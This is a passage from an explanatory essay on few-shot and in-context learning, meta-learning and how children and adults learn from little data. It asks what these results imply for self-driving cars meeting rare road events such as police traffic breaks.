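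Differences between the tests help reconcile the two results. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a scene as new if its full set of objects had never appeared together, so the model might have already seen every pair in a four-object scene. They used real-life photographs, which rarely contain bizarre pairings, and counted a success if the right photograph was among the model's top ten. Qu and Xie sought out unusual pairs and, in their main test, accepted only the model's first answer. A model can thus often get the gist of a new combination, but it makes more mistakes as the combination gets stranger. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also found partial success. Models trained on diverse combinations organised concepts in a way that makes them easier to recombine, but none of the large pretrained models it examined generalised perfectly.

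All of these experiments test recognition. A driving model that recognises every part of a traffic break still has to choose the right action.

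## One-shot and few-shot learning, and the data behind them

After seeing one example each of several new characters or animals, some systems can recognise further examples with fair accuracy, but they all learned from other data beforehand. How far they weaken the first premise, that a learner needs many examples of each kind of situation, depends on how much background data they needed and how closely it resembled the new task.

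### The N-way K-shot test

Researchers usually measure few-shot learning with an N-way K-shot test, as Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues did in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016). They choose N classes that the system never trained on and give it K labelled examples of each, known as the support set. The system must assign new images, called queries, to one of the N classes. In a 5-way 1-shot test, it gets five labelled images, one per class, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The score is an average over many random choices of classes.

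A car on the road faces a harder problem than the one in the test, where somebody has already labelled the support set and the right answer is always one of the N classes. When Hogan met his first traffic break, he had no labelled example of one and no list of five situations to choose from.

### Learning a character as a way of drawing it

The Omniglot benchmark contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each character drawn by 20 people. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used it to compare people with machines. Given one drawing of an unfamiliar character, both had to find the same character among 20 other drawings, each of a different character from the same alphabet.

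Their own system, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a short program for drawing it. It contains a model of how people write, which produces a drawing in four steps:

1. Choose how many strokes the character has, and how many smaller pen movements make up each stroke.
2. Pick the movements from a library, where each movement affects the probability of the next.
3. Decide where each stroke starts, for instance at the end of an earlier stroke or partway along it.
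4. Carry out the program with some wobble and stretching, and turn the path of the pen into an image.

The first three steps define a type of character, $\psi$. The fourth produces one particular set of pen movements, $\theta$, and an image, $I$. For $M$ drawings of the same character, the joint probability is

$$P(\psi,\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(M)},I^{(1)},\dots,I^{(M)}) = P(\psi)\prod_{m=1}^{M}P(I^{(m)}\mid\theta^{(m)})\,P(\theta^{(m)}\mid\psi).$$

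To classify a drawing, BPL searches for the programs most likely to have produced the one example it has, adjusts them to fit each of the 20 candidates, and picks the candidate with the highest value of $P(I^{(2)}\mid I^{(1)})$. If the example is a letter T, the most likely program draws a horizontal stroke and a vertical one that starts halfway along it. With small variations in the strokes, the same program can produce a slanted T, but it can't easily produce a plus sign, where the vertical stroke starts above the horizontal one.

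BPL had an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people, though the people answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. A neural network designed for one-shot comparison had an error rate of 8.0%, and a simpler one 13.5%. BPL's error rate rose to 11.0% when Lake and colleagues disabled part of what it had learned from other alphabets, and to 14.0% when they limited it to one stroke per character.

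BPL needed one example of each new character, but it had already learned from 964 other characters in 30 alphabets. It had 20 drawings of each, or about 19,000 in total, all with a record of the pen's movements. Its designers also built in the idea that characters consist of strokes, so it didn't have to learn this from data. This approach suits handwriting because a few rules about pens explain nearly all of it. A comparable program for traffic would have to model people's reasons for what they do, such as why a police officer zigzags across a freeway.

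### Comparing a new case with an average

Neural networks for few-shot learning usually start with less built-in knowledge. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), Snell, Swersky and Zemel describe one of the simplest. A network $f_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which one can treat as a point in space. The prototype of class $k$ is the average of the embeddings of its support examples $S_k$:

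$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k} f_\phi(x_i).$$

The probability that a query $x$ belongs to class $k$ depends on its squared distance from each prototype:

$$p(k\mid x) = \frac{e^{-\|f_\phi(x)-c_k\|^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\|f_\phi(x)-c_j\|^2}}.$$

Here is an invented example with two coordinates. Two recordings of traffic breaks have embeddings at $(0,1)$ and $(2,1)$, and two recordings of patrol cars racing to a crash have embeddings at $(3,2)$ and $(3,4)$. The prototypes are the averages, $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$. A new recording lands at $(2,1.5)$. Its squared distance from the traffic-break prototype is $1^2+0.5^2=1.25$, and from the other it is $1^2+1.5^2=3.25$. The probability of a traffic break is therefore

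$$\frac{e^{-1.25}}{e^{-1.25}+e^{-3.25}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88.$$

Learning a new class only requires averaging the embeddings of its examples, and the parameters stay fixed. But the method works only if the embedding already separates the two classes. If nothing in the background data required the network to distinguish slow weaving from fast weaving, the prototypes might be at $(1,1)$ and $(1.1,1)$. Even a recording exactly on the traffic-break prototype would get a probability of only about 50% of belonging to that class. A hundred more examples of each class would make the two averages more precise but wouldn't move them apart.

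The method also assigns every recording to one of the two classes, even if it resembles neither. In the original example, a recording at $(10,10)$ is far from both prototypes, with squared distances of 162 and 98, but the formula still assigns it to the crash class with near certainty.

The network learns its embedding through training rounds, called episodes, that have the same format as the test. Each episode draws some classes at random from the background data, splits their examples into a support set and queries, and adjusts $\phi$ to make the right answers more probable. Snell and colleagues trained on 1,200 Omniglot characters, which they turned into 4,800 classes by rotating them. In a 20-way test with one example of each character, the network classified 96.0% of queries correctly.

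That looks close to human performance, but the task was easier than the one people did, because the 20 characters came from a mixture of alphabets. In a later review, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, retrained the same method on the original task and varied the background data. These are the error rates when all 20 characters come from one alphabet:

| Learner | 5 background alphabets | 30 background alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated copies |
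|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 4.0–4.3% | 3.3% | not tested |
| Simple neural network | 23.2% | 13.5% | not tested |
| Prototypical network | 30.1% | 13.7% | 6.0% |

Every result in the table uses one example of each new character. The neural networks' performance changes with the background data, and the prototypical network's error more than doubled when that data was cut from 30 alphabets to five. BPL's error hardly rose, because its built-in knowledge of strokes made up for the missing data. Lake and colleagues consider five alphabets closer to human experience, since most people can read only one or a few.

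Photographs were harder for these small networks. Snell and colleagues trained their network on 64 background classes of 600 photographs each. In a 5-way test, it got 49.4% right when given one example per class and 68.2% when given five.

### Learning a starting point

Prototypical networks can only classify, while model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) can also teach a network to fit curves or control a simulated robot. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) aimed to find parameters that could be adapted to a new task with a few steps of ordinary training.

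Training has two nested loops. The inner loop takes a practice task $i$, starts from the shared parameters $\theta$, and makes one adjustment using $K$ examples of that task:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta).$$

Here $L_i$ is the error on the task and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The outer loop measures how well the adjusted parameters do on fresh examples of the same task. It then changes the starting point so that the adjusted versions would have done better across a batch of tasks:

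$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i(\theta_i').$$

The step size $\beta$ plays the same role as $\alpha$. For a new task, only the inner loop runs, starting from the final $\theta$.

Finn and colleagues illustrated this with sine waves that differed in height and horizontal shift. Each task was to reproduce one wave from a few points on it. Ordinary training on all the waves together gave a poor starting point, because different waves require different outputs for the same input and the network learned something near their average. Given five points from a new wave, this network had a mean squared error of 2.41 after one training step and 2.19 after ten, compared with 0.67 and 0.35 for the MAML network.

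The MAML network could complete a wave even when all the points it was given came from one half of the range, because every practice task had been a sine wave. It would presumably have produced a wave from five points on a straight line too.

Training for the 5-way Omniglot tests took 60,000 rounds of 32 tasks each, or about 1.9 million tasks, all made by recombining 1,200 characters and their rotated copies.

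In test-time training, engineers run something like the inner loop on a model that never went through the outer one. When a new task arrives, they make variations of its few examples, train the model on them briefly, record its answer, and discard the changes to the model. The technique has helped with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that a later section covers. Another version needs no labels, because the model trains on an exercise made from the new input, such as working out how far a photograph is rotated. This might adapt a car's vision to fog or a dirty lens, but it wouldn't teach the car how to drive in fog.

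### Examples in the prompt

Few-shot learning with language was much weaker in 2016. Vinyals and colleagues showed a network five words it had not trained on, each with a sentence from which that word had been removed, and asked which of the five was missing from another sentence. It was right 32.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Four years later, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could perform many language tasks after a few examples in its prompt. A user could write three English words with their French translations, add a fourth English word, and get its translation.

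This is in-context learning, in which a model uses examples or instructions in its input while its parameters stay the same. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of text, and did not train it on few-shot episodes.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, on sequences of Omniglot characters to find out what produces the ability (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022). Each sequence had eight labelled characters followed by one for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by storing the labels in its parameters. For the test, Chan and colleagues took two characters the model had never seen, labelled them 0 and 1 at random, and gave four examples of each. Only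 a model that used these examples could beat 50%.

In-context learning needed bursty training data, in which a character that appeared once in a sequence tended to appear again. It also needed many rare classes. Performance improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotated and mirrored copies raised that number to 12,800. Ordinary text has both properties. An unusual surname may be very rare overall but appear ten times in one article, so a model can predict it better from the article's earlier text than from what it stored in training.

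At first, models were good at either learning from context or storing labels, but not both. A model could do both when the $i$-th most common class had a frequency roughly proportional to $1/i$, the same pattern as in Feldman's worked case. But it stored labels only for common classes. When the sequence contained no examples of a rare training class, its accuracy on that class stayed at chance. The model had therefore learned from the long tail how to use examples of a rare class, but had not learned the rare classes themselves. These were small handwriting models, so the result may not carry over exactly to large language models or to driving.

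### How many tasks it takes

When a model answers correctly after a few examples, it may have learned the task from them or recognised it from its training. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) draws this distinction. It is hard to test in a language model because nobody can list all the tasks in the training text. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied a case where they could list every training task.

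Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied eight inputs by fixed weights and added the results, plus some noise. The transformer received up to 16 worked examples and predicted the next answer. The training rules came from a fixed list, and the test used rules that were not on it.

A simpler version with one input shows what was at stake. Suppose the training list contains only $y=x$ and $y=3x$, and the new rule is $y=5x$. A learner that assumes the rule is on the list weighs the two candidates by how well they fit, giving each a weight proportional to

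$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-wx_j)^2\right),$$

where $w$ is the candidate's slope and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. It will settle on $y=3x$, the nearer of the two, and no number of examples will change that. A learner that allows any slope can use ridge regression, which here gives the estimate

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_j x_jy_j}{\sum_j x_j^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$ and noiseless examples at $x=1$, this learner estimates a slope of 4 after one example and 4.9 after ten.

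With up to about 64 rules on the list, the trained transformer behaved like the learner restricted to the list. With many more, it came close to ridge regression and could learn new rules. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below this threshold, more training examples of the same rules made the model behave more like the restricted learner, whereas above it they made the model better at new rules.

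If driving models behave similarly, a company with recordings of too few kinds of situation could make its model worse at new kinds by collecting more recordings of the same ones. It is far from certain that they do, because nobody knows how to count kinds of driving situation in this sense, and the threshold rose with the number of inputs. The new rules also closely resembled the old ones, since all were weighted sums of eight inputs with weights drawn from the same distribution.

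### A learner trained on invented tables

A model's practice tasks can be artificial. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced TabPFN, a transformer for tables such as a hospital's records, with a row for each patient and a column for the outcome. Given some rows with known outcomes and others without, TabPFN predicts the missing outcomes without changing its parameters.

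TabPFN learned to do this from millions of synthetic tables, around 130 million according to Macinchem, a website about chemistry software. Hollmann and colleagues spent four hours tuning an ensemble of the strongest competing methods, and TabPFN outperformed it in 2.8 seconds.

TabPFN's results are among the strongest recent ones for learning from small datasets, though "small" here can mean thousands of rows, whereas one-shot learning uses a single example per class. Prior Labs (2025), which develops TabPFN, gave the model's limits as 10,000 rows, 500 columns and ten classes. It recommends a successor, TabPFN-2.5, for up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

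TabPFN shows that background data can be entirely artificial if the artificial tasks resemble real ones closely enough. Its designers had to decide what a realistic table looks like, much as Lake and colleagues had to decide how people draw characters. Tables from medicine and physics have enough in common for one generator to cover both. A later section considers whether a simulator can do the same for rare road events.

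### What stood behind the few examples

These systems use vastly different amounts of background data, measured in different units, so the table below gives only a sense of scale.

| System | Examples of the new task | Background data |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 1 drawing per character | 964 characters, about 19,000 drawings with pen movements |
| Prototypical network | 1 or 5 drawings per character | 1,200 characters, rotated to make 4,800 classes |
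| MAML | 1 or 5 drawings per character | 1,200 characters, recombined into about 1.9 million tasks |
| Transformer of Raventós and colleagues | Up to 16 worked examples | More than 16,000 rules, 128 million training sequences |
| TabPFN | Up to 10,000 rows | About 130 million synthetic tables |
| GPT-3 | A few examples in the prompt | About 300 billion tokens of text |

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, analysed how practice on some tasks reduces the number of examples that others need. He assumed that a learner's tasks all come from one "environment", a probability distribution over tasks. Suppose a neural network learns a single set of features to use for all of them. Up to constant factors, the number of examples that is enough for each task is

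$$a + \frac{b}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of practice tasks, $a$ is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and $b$ measures the complexity of the features the network has to choose from.

If $a=10$ and $b=10{,}000$, a network that learns a single task needs about 10,000 examples. With 100 tasks it needs 110 examples of each, and with 10,000 tasks only 11 of each. Once it has the right features, it needs about ten examples to learn a new task. But learning all 10,000 tasks takes 110,000 examples in total, compared with about 10,000 for a single task. Baxter's bound on the number of practice tasks is also proportional to $b$, so the network may need thousands of tasks before the guarantee extends to new ones. In an experiment that Baxter describes, though, a measure of similarity learned from only 400 Japanese characters was used to recognise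 2,600 others.

The guarantee covers average performance on new tasks from the same environment, and Baxter points out that performance on some of them could still be very bad. If the best error achievable with the learned features averages 1% across tasks, it could still be 50% or more on as many as 2% of tasks, which could include every task of one rare kind. Average error on a single task can likewise be low despite high error on rare inputs. The guarantee does not cover tasks from outside the environment.

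### When the new task is unlike the old ones

Vinyals and colleagues tested what happens when the background data contains nothing similar to the new classes. They used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with about 1,200 pictures in each. They first removed 118 classes at random, trained a network on the rest, and ran 5-way 1-shot tests on the removed classes, where it was right 93.2% of the time. When they instead removed all 118 dog classes and tested on dogs, accuracy fell to 58.8%.

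Both experiments used about a million photographs as background data. But when classes are removed at random, losing one breed of terrier usually leaves others in the data, and a network that has learned to tell those apart can use the same features for the missing breed. When all the dogs were removed, the network's training hardly required it to learn what distinguishes one breed from another. Comparing raw pixels got 41.4% on the dogs, and a classifier trained on all the classes got about 99%. Training on a million photographs of other things therefore closed less than a third of the gap between pixel comparison and that classifier.

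Vinyals and colleagues suspected that the poor results on the dog tests were partly due to their practice tasks, which used random mixtures of classes, whereas the dog tests required fine distinctions between similar ones. They suggested practising on sets of similar classes. This might help, but someone would have to know in advance that the new task would require fine distinctions.

Smaller changes also reduce accuracy. After training on Omniglot, the same method got 93.8% in a 20-way test on new Omniglot characters but only 72% in a 10-way test on handwritten digits from another dataset, although ten choices should be easier than twenty. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) reports a similar weakness in large modern models that read text from images, which still perform poorly on all but a handful of the world's scripts.

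In-context learning also depends on resemblance to the training data. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer on some types of mathematical function in synthetic experiments, then put examples of other types in its input. The transformer often failed to learn the new types. It behaved roughly as if it were picking a function of a familiar type and fitting it to the examples, much as the restricted learner above settles on $y=3x$.

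### What remains of the first premise

Few-shot learning shows that the first premise is too strong. A learner can learn a rare case from one or a few examples, but it still needs many examples of related cases, or designers who supply equivalent knowledge. This helps a robotaxi company, which may never record 7,200 traffic breaks but can record thousands of other encounters with police officers who direct, block or escort traffic.

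It is hard to know which cases are related. Dogs and cats seem similar to people, yet a network trained on photographs of cats and everything else except dogs did poorly on dogs. A model trained on recordings of officers directing cars through a junction might learn that an officer's movements are instructions, or only that a raised palm means stop. Engineers can find out by testing the model on rare cases they already have, but they can't test it on a kind of event they haven't thought of.

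Few-shot accuracy is also low by the standards of driving. In the earlier example of ten thousand rare kinds of event, Waymo's fleet would meet about 500 such events a week. If the cars mishandled 4% of them, about the error rate of the better systems on Omniglot, they would make 20 mistakes a week. Many would be harmless, but the error rate could be higher because driving scenes are much harder to classify than handwritten characters.

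One-shot learning can help a fleet of cars only from the second time a kind of event occurs, because the first occurrence has to supply the example. A car that meets the event for the first time has no support set. Afterwards, someone has to notice the event, decide what the car should have done, and add the labelled recording to the training data or the model's input.

In the example, the fleet would meet about 26,000 rare events in its first year. Each of the ten thousand kinds would have a 93% chance of occurring at least once, so about 9,300 of those events would be the first of their kind. Even with perfect one-shot learning from every recording, the cars would have no earlier example for more than a third of the rare events they met that year.

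A description can sometimes replace the missing example. Snell and colleagues made a zero-shot version of their network that computes a bird species' prototype from a written description, with no labelled photographs of that species. Similarly, a model would need no recordings of traffic breaks if it could connect the DMV's written advice on them to what its cameras show. But someone has to write the description before the event. A wholly new kind of event has neither an example nor a description, so the model has to work out the right action from more general knowledge.

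## How people handle situations they have not met before

The third premise of the argument against relying on data is that people can handle rare situations with few or no examples, and that they do so by reasoning from general knowledge. The amount of data people need is easiest to measure for language, because researchers can count the words a child hears, while there is no agreed unit for experience on the road.

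### The gap in words

Children hear between $10^7$ and $10^8$ words in early development, while large language models often train on $10^{12}$ to $10^{13}$, according to *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026). Such a model therefore gets between ten thousand and a million times as many words as a child.

A language model trained on a child-sized amount of text does not learn like a child. Feng and colleagues trained small language models on transcripts of speech from home videos, recorded from the point of view of children aged 6 to 36 months. They tested each model on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A version of GPT-2 picked the grammatical sentence 55% of the time on average when trained on one family's speech, and 67% when trained on all 20 families' speech (about 2.8 million tokens). On questions about basic world knowledge, such as which of two events is plausible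 in a given setting, the models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. But even the pooled transcripts contain far fewer words than a child may hear by age three, and the models, unlike children, could not see or handle objects.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026) trained a separate model on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. Each model predicted speech from its own home better than speech from the others. Words that had never occurred in the model's training data made up only about 6% of the words in the test but accounted for about 95% of this advantage.

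Children also master kinds of sentence that they almost never hear. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", *himself* would be wrong because the word has to refer to the girl. Linguists call this rule binding. A second rule governs questions. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, a speaker moves *will* to the front, even though *did* comes first. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, built training texts that resemble what children hear. Sentences that directly illustrate binding made up about 0.07% of the text, and those that directly illustrate the question rule about 0.2%. Earlier research found that children reach nearly adult accuracy on binding at about six and apply the question rule consistently from about four and a half.

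Yang and colleagues trained transformers on up to 100 million words, about twice the most that a child is likely to hear by age five. A model got a pair of sentences right if it gave the grammatical one the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training text | Binding | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 53% | 55% |
| 30 million words | 57% | 53% |
| 50 million words | 62% | 54% |
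| 100 million words | 73% | 52% |
| GPT-2, 40 gigabytes of text | 78% | 79% |

The children took different tests from the models, so Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly. Still, the models learned binding slowly, and they made no progress on questions when trained on no more words than a child hears growing up. More data and larger models eventually help, since GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every type of sentence in the benchmark.

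One of their experiments counts against the first premise, that a learner needs many examples of each kind of situation. They removed every sentence that directly illustrated the rules and retrained the models. At 50 million words, accuracy on binding was 65% without the direct examples and 62% with them. The models had learned what they knew of the rule from related sentences. Yang and colleagues also tried giving models a head start, for instance by training them first on nested brackets or steering their attention along each sentence's grammatical structure. This improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the rare sentence types, so it is still unclear what children bring to the task that the models lack.

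### Learning that speeds up

Children may need fewer words because they get better at learning as they go. Frank (2026) tested this idea in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, using records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child's parents had completed a standard checklist at least three times, marking which words the child said.

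Frank used an accumulator model. Each time a child hears a word, a drop of evidence falls into that word's bucket, and the child starts to say the word when the bucket is full. In his version the size of the drops can change with age. The probability that child $i$ says word $j$ at age $t$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i(t)-\delta_j)}}, \qquad \theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i\log\frac{t}{a_0} + \log H,$$

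where $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of the word, $\theta_i$ the child's ability, $\xi_i$ the child's basic efficiency, $a_0$ a reference age and $H$ a constant for waking hours. The exponent $\kappa$ is the important quantity. The odds that the child says the word, $P/(1-P)$, grow in proportion to $t^\kappa$. If $\kappa = 1$, every drop is the same size and evidence builds up in proportion to time. If $\kappa$ is larger than 1, later drops are bigger.

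Frank's estimates of the exponent $\kappa$ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five sets of records. If a child has a 25% chance of saying some word at 20 months, the chance at 22 months would be about 27% with $\kappa = 1$ and about 49% with $\kappa = 11$. With $\kappa = 11$, an hour of speech at 30 months adds about 58 times as much evidence as an hour at 20 months. Frank also estimated that the number of times children hear a word before saying it falls steeply with age. For example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and say it the next day.

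For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He followed single models through training and trained a series of models on increasing amounts of text. In both cases, $\kappa$ clustered around 1, which means that each doubling of the data removed about the same fraction of the error that more data could still remove.

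Frank suggests that children's language learning accelerates because their memory and processing speed improve, and because they use the language they already know to interpret what they hear next. He thinks the order of the input is an unlikely cause, because parents don't usually tune their speech closely to a child's level, and arranging text from simple to complex doesn't help language models.

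As Frank says, the evidence is a statistical fit, not an experiment. The checklists depend on parents' reports and partly reflect how much a child talks. The size of $\kappa$ also calls for some caution, because it measures how steeply the odds rise, which could have another cause. If children began to say a word only after hearing it about fifty times, with every hearing counting equally, the odds would rise about as steeply as Frank found. But that would not explain why later words need fewer hearings, so the case for acceleration does not depend on $\kappa$ alone.

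GPT-2 is also small by current standards. Larger language models learn to learn, through in-context learning, but Frank points out that this ability usually appears only after training on far more data than a child receives.

### What people bring with them

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a 2016 cognitive science paper, set out an influential account of how people learn efficiently. On this account, people build causal models as well as recognising patterns. These models rest on knowledge that appears early in childhood, about how physical objects behave and about other people's goals. People also build new ideas from parts of old ones, as Bayesian Program Learning builds handwritten characters from pen strokes.

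Hogan's reasoning at his first traffic break fits this account. He inferred what the officer wanted from how the patrol car moved, which required him to know about officers and their purposes but hardly anything about traffic breaks.

People may also handle new situations by analogy, as Melanie Mitchell has emphasised. An analogy carries over the relations between things even when the things look different. A driver might compare the patrol car to the safety car in a motor race, or to a teacher who walks backwards in front of a class with her arms spread. In each case, someone in charge moves slowly in front of a group that is supposed to stay behind.

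In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found a way to measure how much each kind of knowledge contributes. They designed a simple game in which a figure has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, fetch a key and reach a door. They did not tell players the goal. They then redrew the game to hide one kind of cue at a time, without changing its rules or layout, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

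| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the key, door, ladders and dangers | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background patterns hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
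| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

Specific knowledge of keys and spikes mattered less than general assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike. Players' knowledge also shaped their routes. In the original game nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when the objects appeared as plain blocks. With all the cues hidden, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

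Dubey and colleagues checked whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see by running a learning program on a smaller version, which it explored by seeking out whatever it could not yet predict. Hiding the meaning of objects, their location or the walkable surfaces made no significant difference to the program. The program took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

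The experiment strongly supports the claim that people depend on prior knowledge, but it doesn't show that people without that knowledge learn as slowly as machines. In another, smaller game, players needed about 3,000 key inputs, or 6,500 after Dubey and colleagues replaced the familiar pictures, while the program needed about 4 million for each version. At the same rate of input, people who played the larger game for 20 minutes without any visual cues about objects would have made roughly 65,000 inputs, about a sixtieth of the program's total on the smaller one. They still had other knowledge, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key means left.

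The game also had no people in it whose intentions a player could read, and those are what matter most in a traffic break.

### New objects, fixed vision

A model can match people more closely if it starts with good vision. In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people computer-generated objects of unfamiliar shapes. On each trial, an image of one of two objects appeared for a fifth of a second, from a new angle and against a new background. The person pressed one of two keys and learned whether the choice was right. Accuracy was 50% on the first trial, by design, and 65% on the second. People needed about six examples to reach 90% of their final accuracy, which was 87% after a hundred trials.

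Lee and DiCarlo gave the same task to 2,408 models. Each model used a fixed image network, already trained on a standard set of photographs, and learned only how to weigh its outputs. This approach resembles prototypical networks. The best model came surprisingly close to the human learning curves.

*An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans* (Lee and DiCarlo), an earlier version of the study with 1,932 models, found that every model did worse than people over the first five trials, but many had matched or overtaken them by the last few. The models also coped less well than people when they had seen each object only once and the next image was blurred, noisy, rescaled or missing pixels. People therefore kept an advantage in the first few examples, which matter most for rare cases.

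Lee and DiCarlo compared seven simple learning rules and found that the choice of image network explained 99.4% of the variation in how closely the models resembled people, while the choice of learning rule explained only 0.1%. Among the models tested, the visual features a model had already learned therefore mattered far more than how it learned from new examples, though a very different kind of learning rule might have had a larger effect.

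### Sixteen years before the first lesson

People can learn to drive in under a hundred hours, probably because they already know a lot about the world. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours, and has spent them watching things move, avoiding collisions, crossing roads, sitting in cars and working out what other people want. Driving lessons add about 0.1% to that. In machine learning terms, the lessons are fine-tuning, the brief further training of a model that has already learned a great deal. A driving model that starts with random parameters has to learn both what an object is and when to give way from the same recordings.

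An essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI researchers, argues that most of the gap between people and machines disappears in a like-for-like comparison. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views it discusses, objected in the comments. The essay estimates that a child has received about 15 times as much data by age 12 as a language model trained on 40 trillion tokens of text. A child's eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, adjusted for the overlap between the two eyes, which comes to about $2.4\times10^{15}$ bits over the 200 million seconds the child is awake before turning 12. The text contains about $1.6\times10^{14}$ bits, if each token carries four.

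The LessWrong essay acknowledges that much of that visual data is repetitive. Byrnes raised a more serious difficulty: people born blind, and even people who are both deaf and blind, are about as competent as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. If human ability depended on the volume of sensory data, they should be far behind. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about language, which blind children learn without any visual input.

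People also get some background from evolution. The human genome cannot store much detail, because its roughly 3 billion base pairs hold at most 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. But evolution may have given people drives such as curiosity and a brain that quickly learns about objects and people. According to the essay, hundreds of millions of years of selection are a form of training that engineers would have to replace by some other means.

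Size may matter as well. The essay puts the brain at about 150 trillion synapses, and estimates that the computer in a recent Tesla has room for about 32 billion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, which is a crude equation, the brain is more than 4,000 times as large, and larger models need less data. A commenter answered with a calculation by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A widely used formula for a language model's error is

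$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. When developers divide their computing power well between size and data, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would get rid of the first of these, so the second could nearly double without any increase in error. With $\beta$ at about 0.28, that reduces the data needed by a factor of roughly ten. The gap in words is at least a factor of ten thousand, so size alone cannot close it, at least for models that follow this formula.

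Better algorithms can also get more out of each example. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a game and plans inside it, averaged above the human benchmark across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each, and beat people on 15 of them. On Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore sensibly, it scored 100 against a human score of about 70,000. Byrnes objects to crediting such programs with only two hours of experience when they also practise on a great many imagined or replayed games. He argues that people take in little else while replaying events mentally, so their replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it.

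He accepts that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of lessons with Waymo's data is unfair, because the teenager also has life experience. His main objection is that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, add 30 hours of driving, and get a driver as good as a person. If somebody could, he says, it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The essay's author replied that it might not be easier, since the result might be too big for a car's computer, but agreed that some algorithmic ideas are still missing. He gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

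The essay is persuasive about where the human advantage comes from, and Byrnes is persuasive that engineers cannot yet reproduce it. Premise 3 still holds, because "general knowledge" means a lifetime of background learning. But the exchange weakens a conclusion that people often draw from the premise, that learning from data is the wrong method, since a teenager's general knowledge also came largely from data, though not from recordings of traffic.

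### Where people do badly

New drivers are a natural test of the premise because they have plenty of general knowledge but little driving experience. In the United States, drivers aged 16 to 19 have roughly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, which suggests that general knowledge can't replace practice. However, teenagers also take more risks, so inexperience may not explain the whole difference. The figure is also weak evidence about unprecedented situations, because many of these crashes come from speeding or failing to look.

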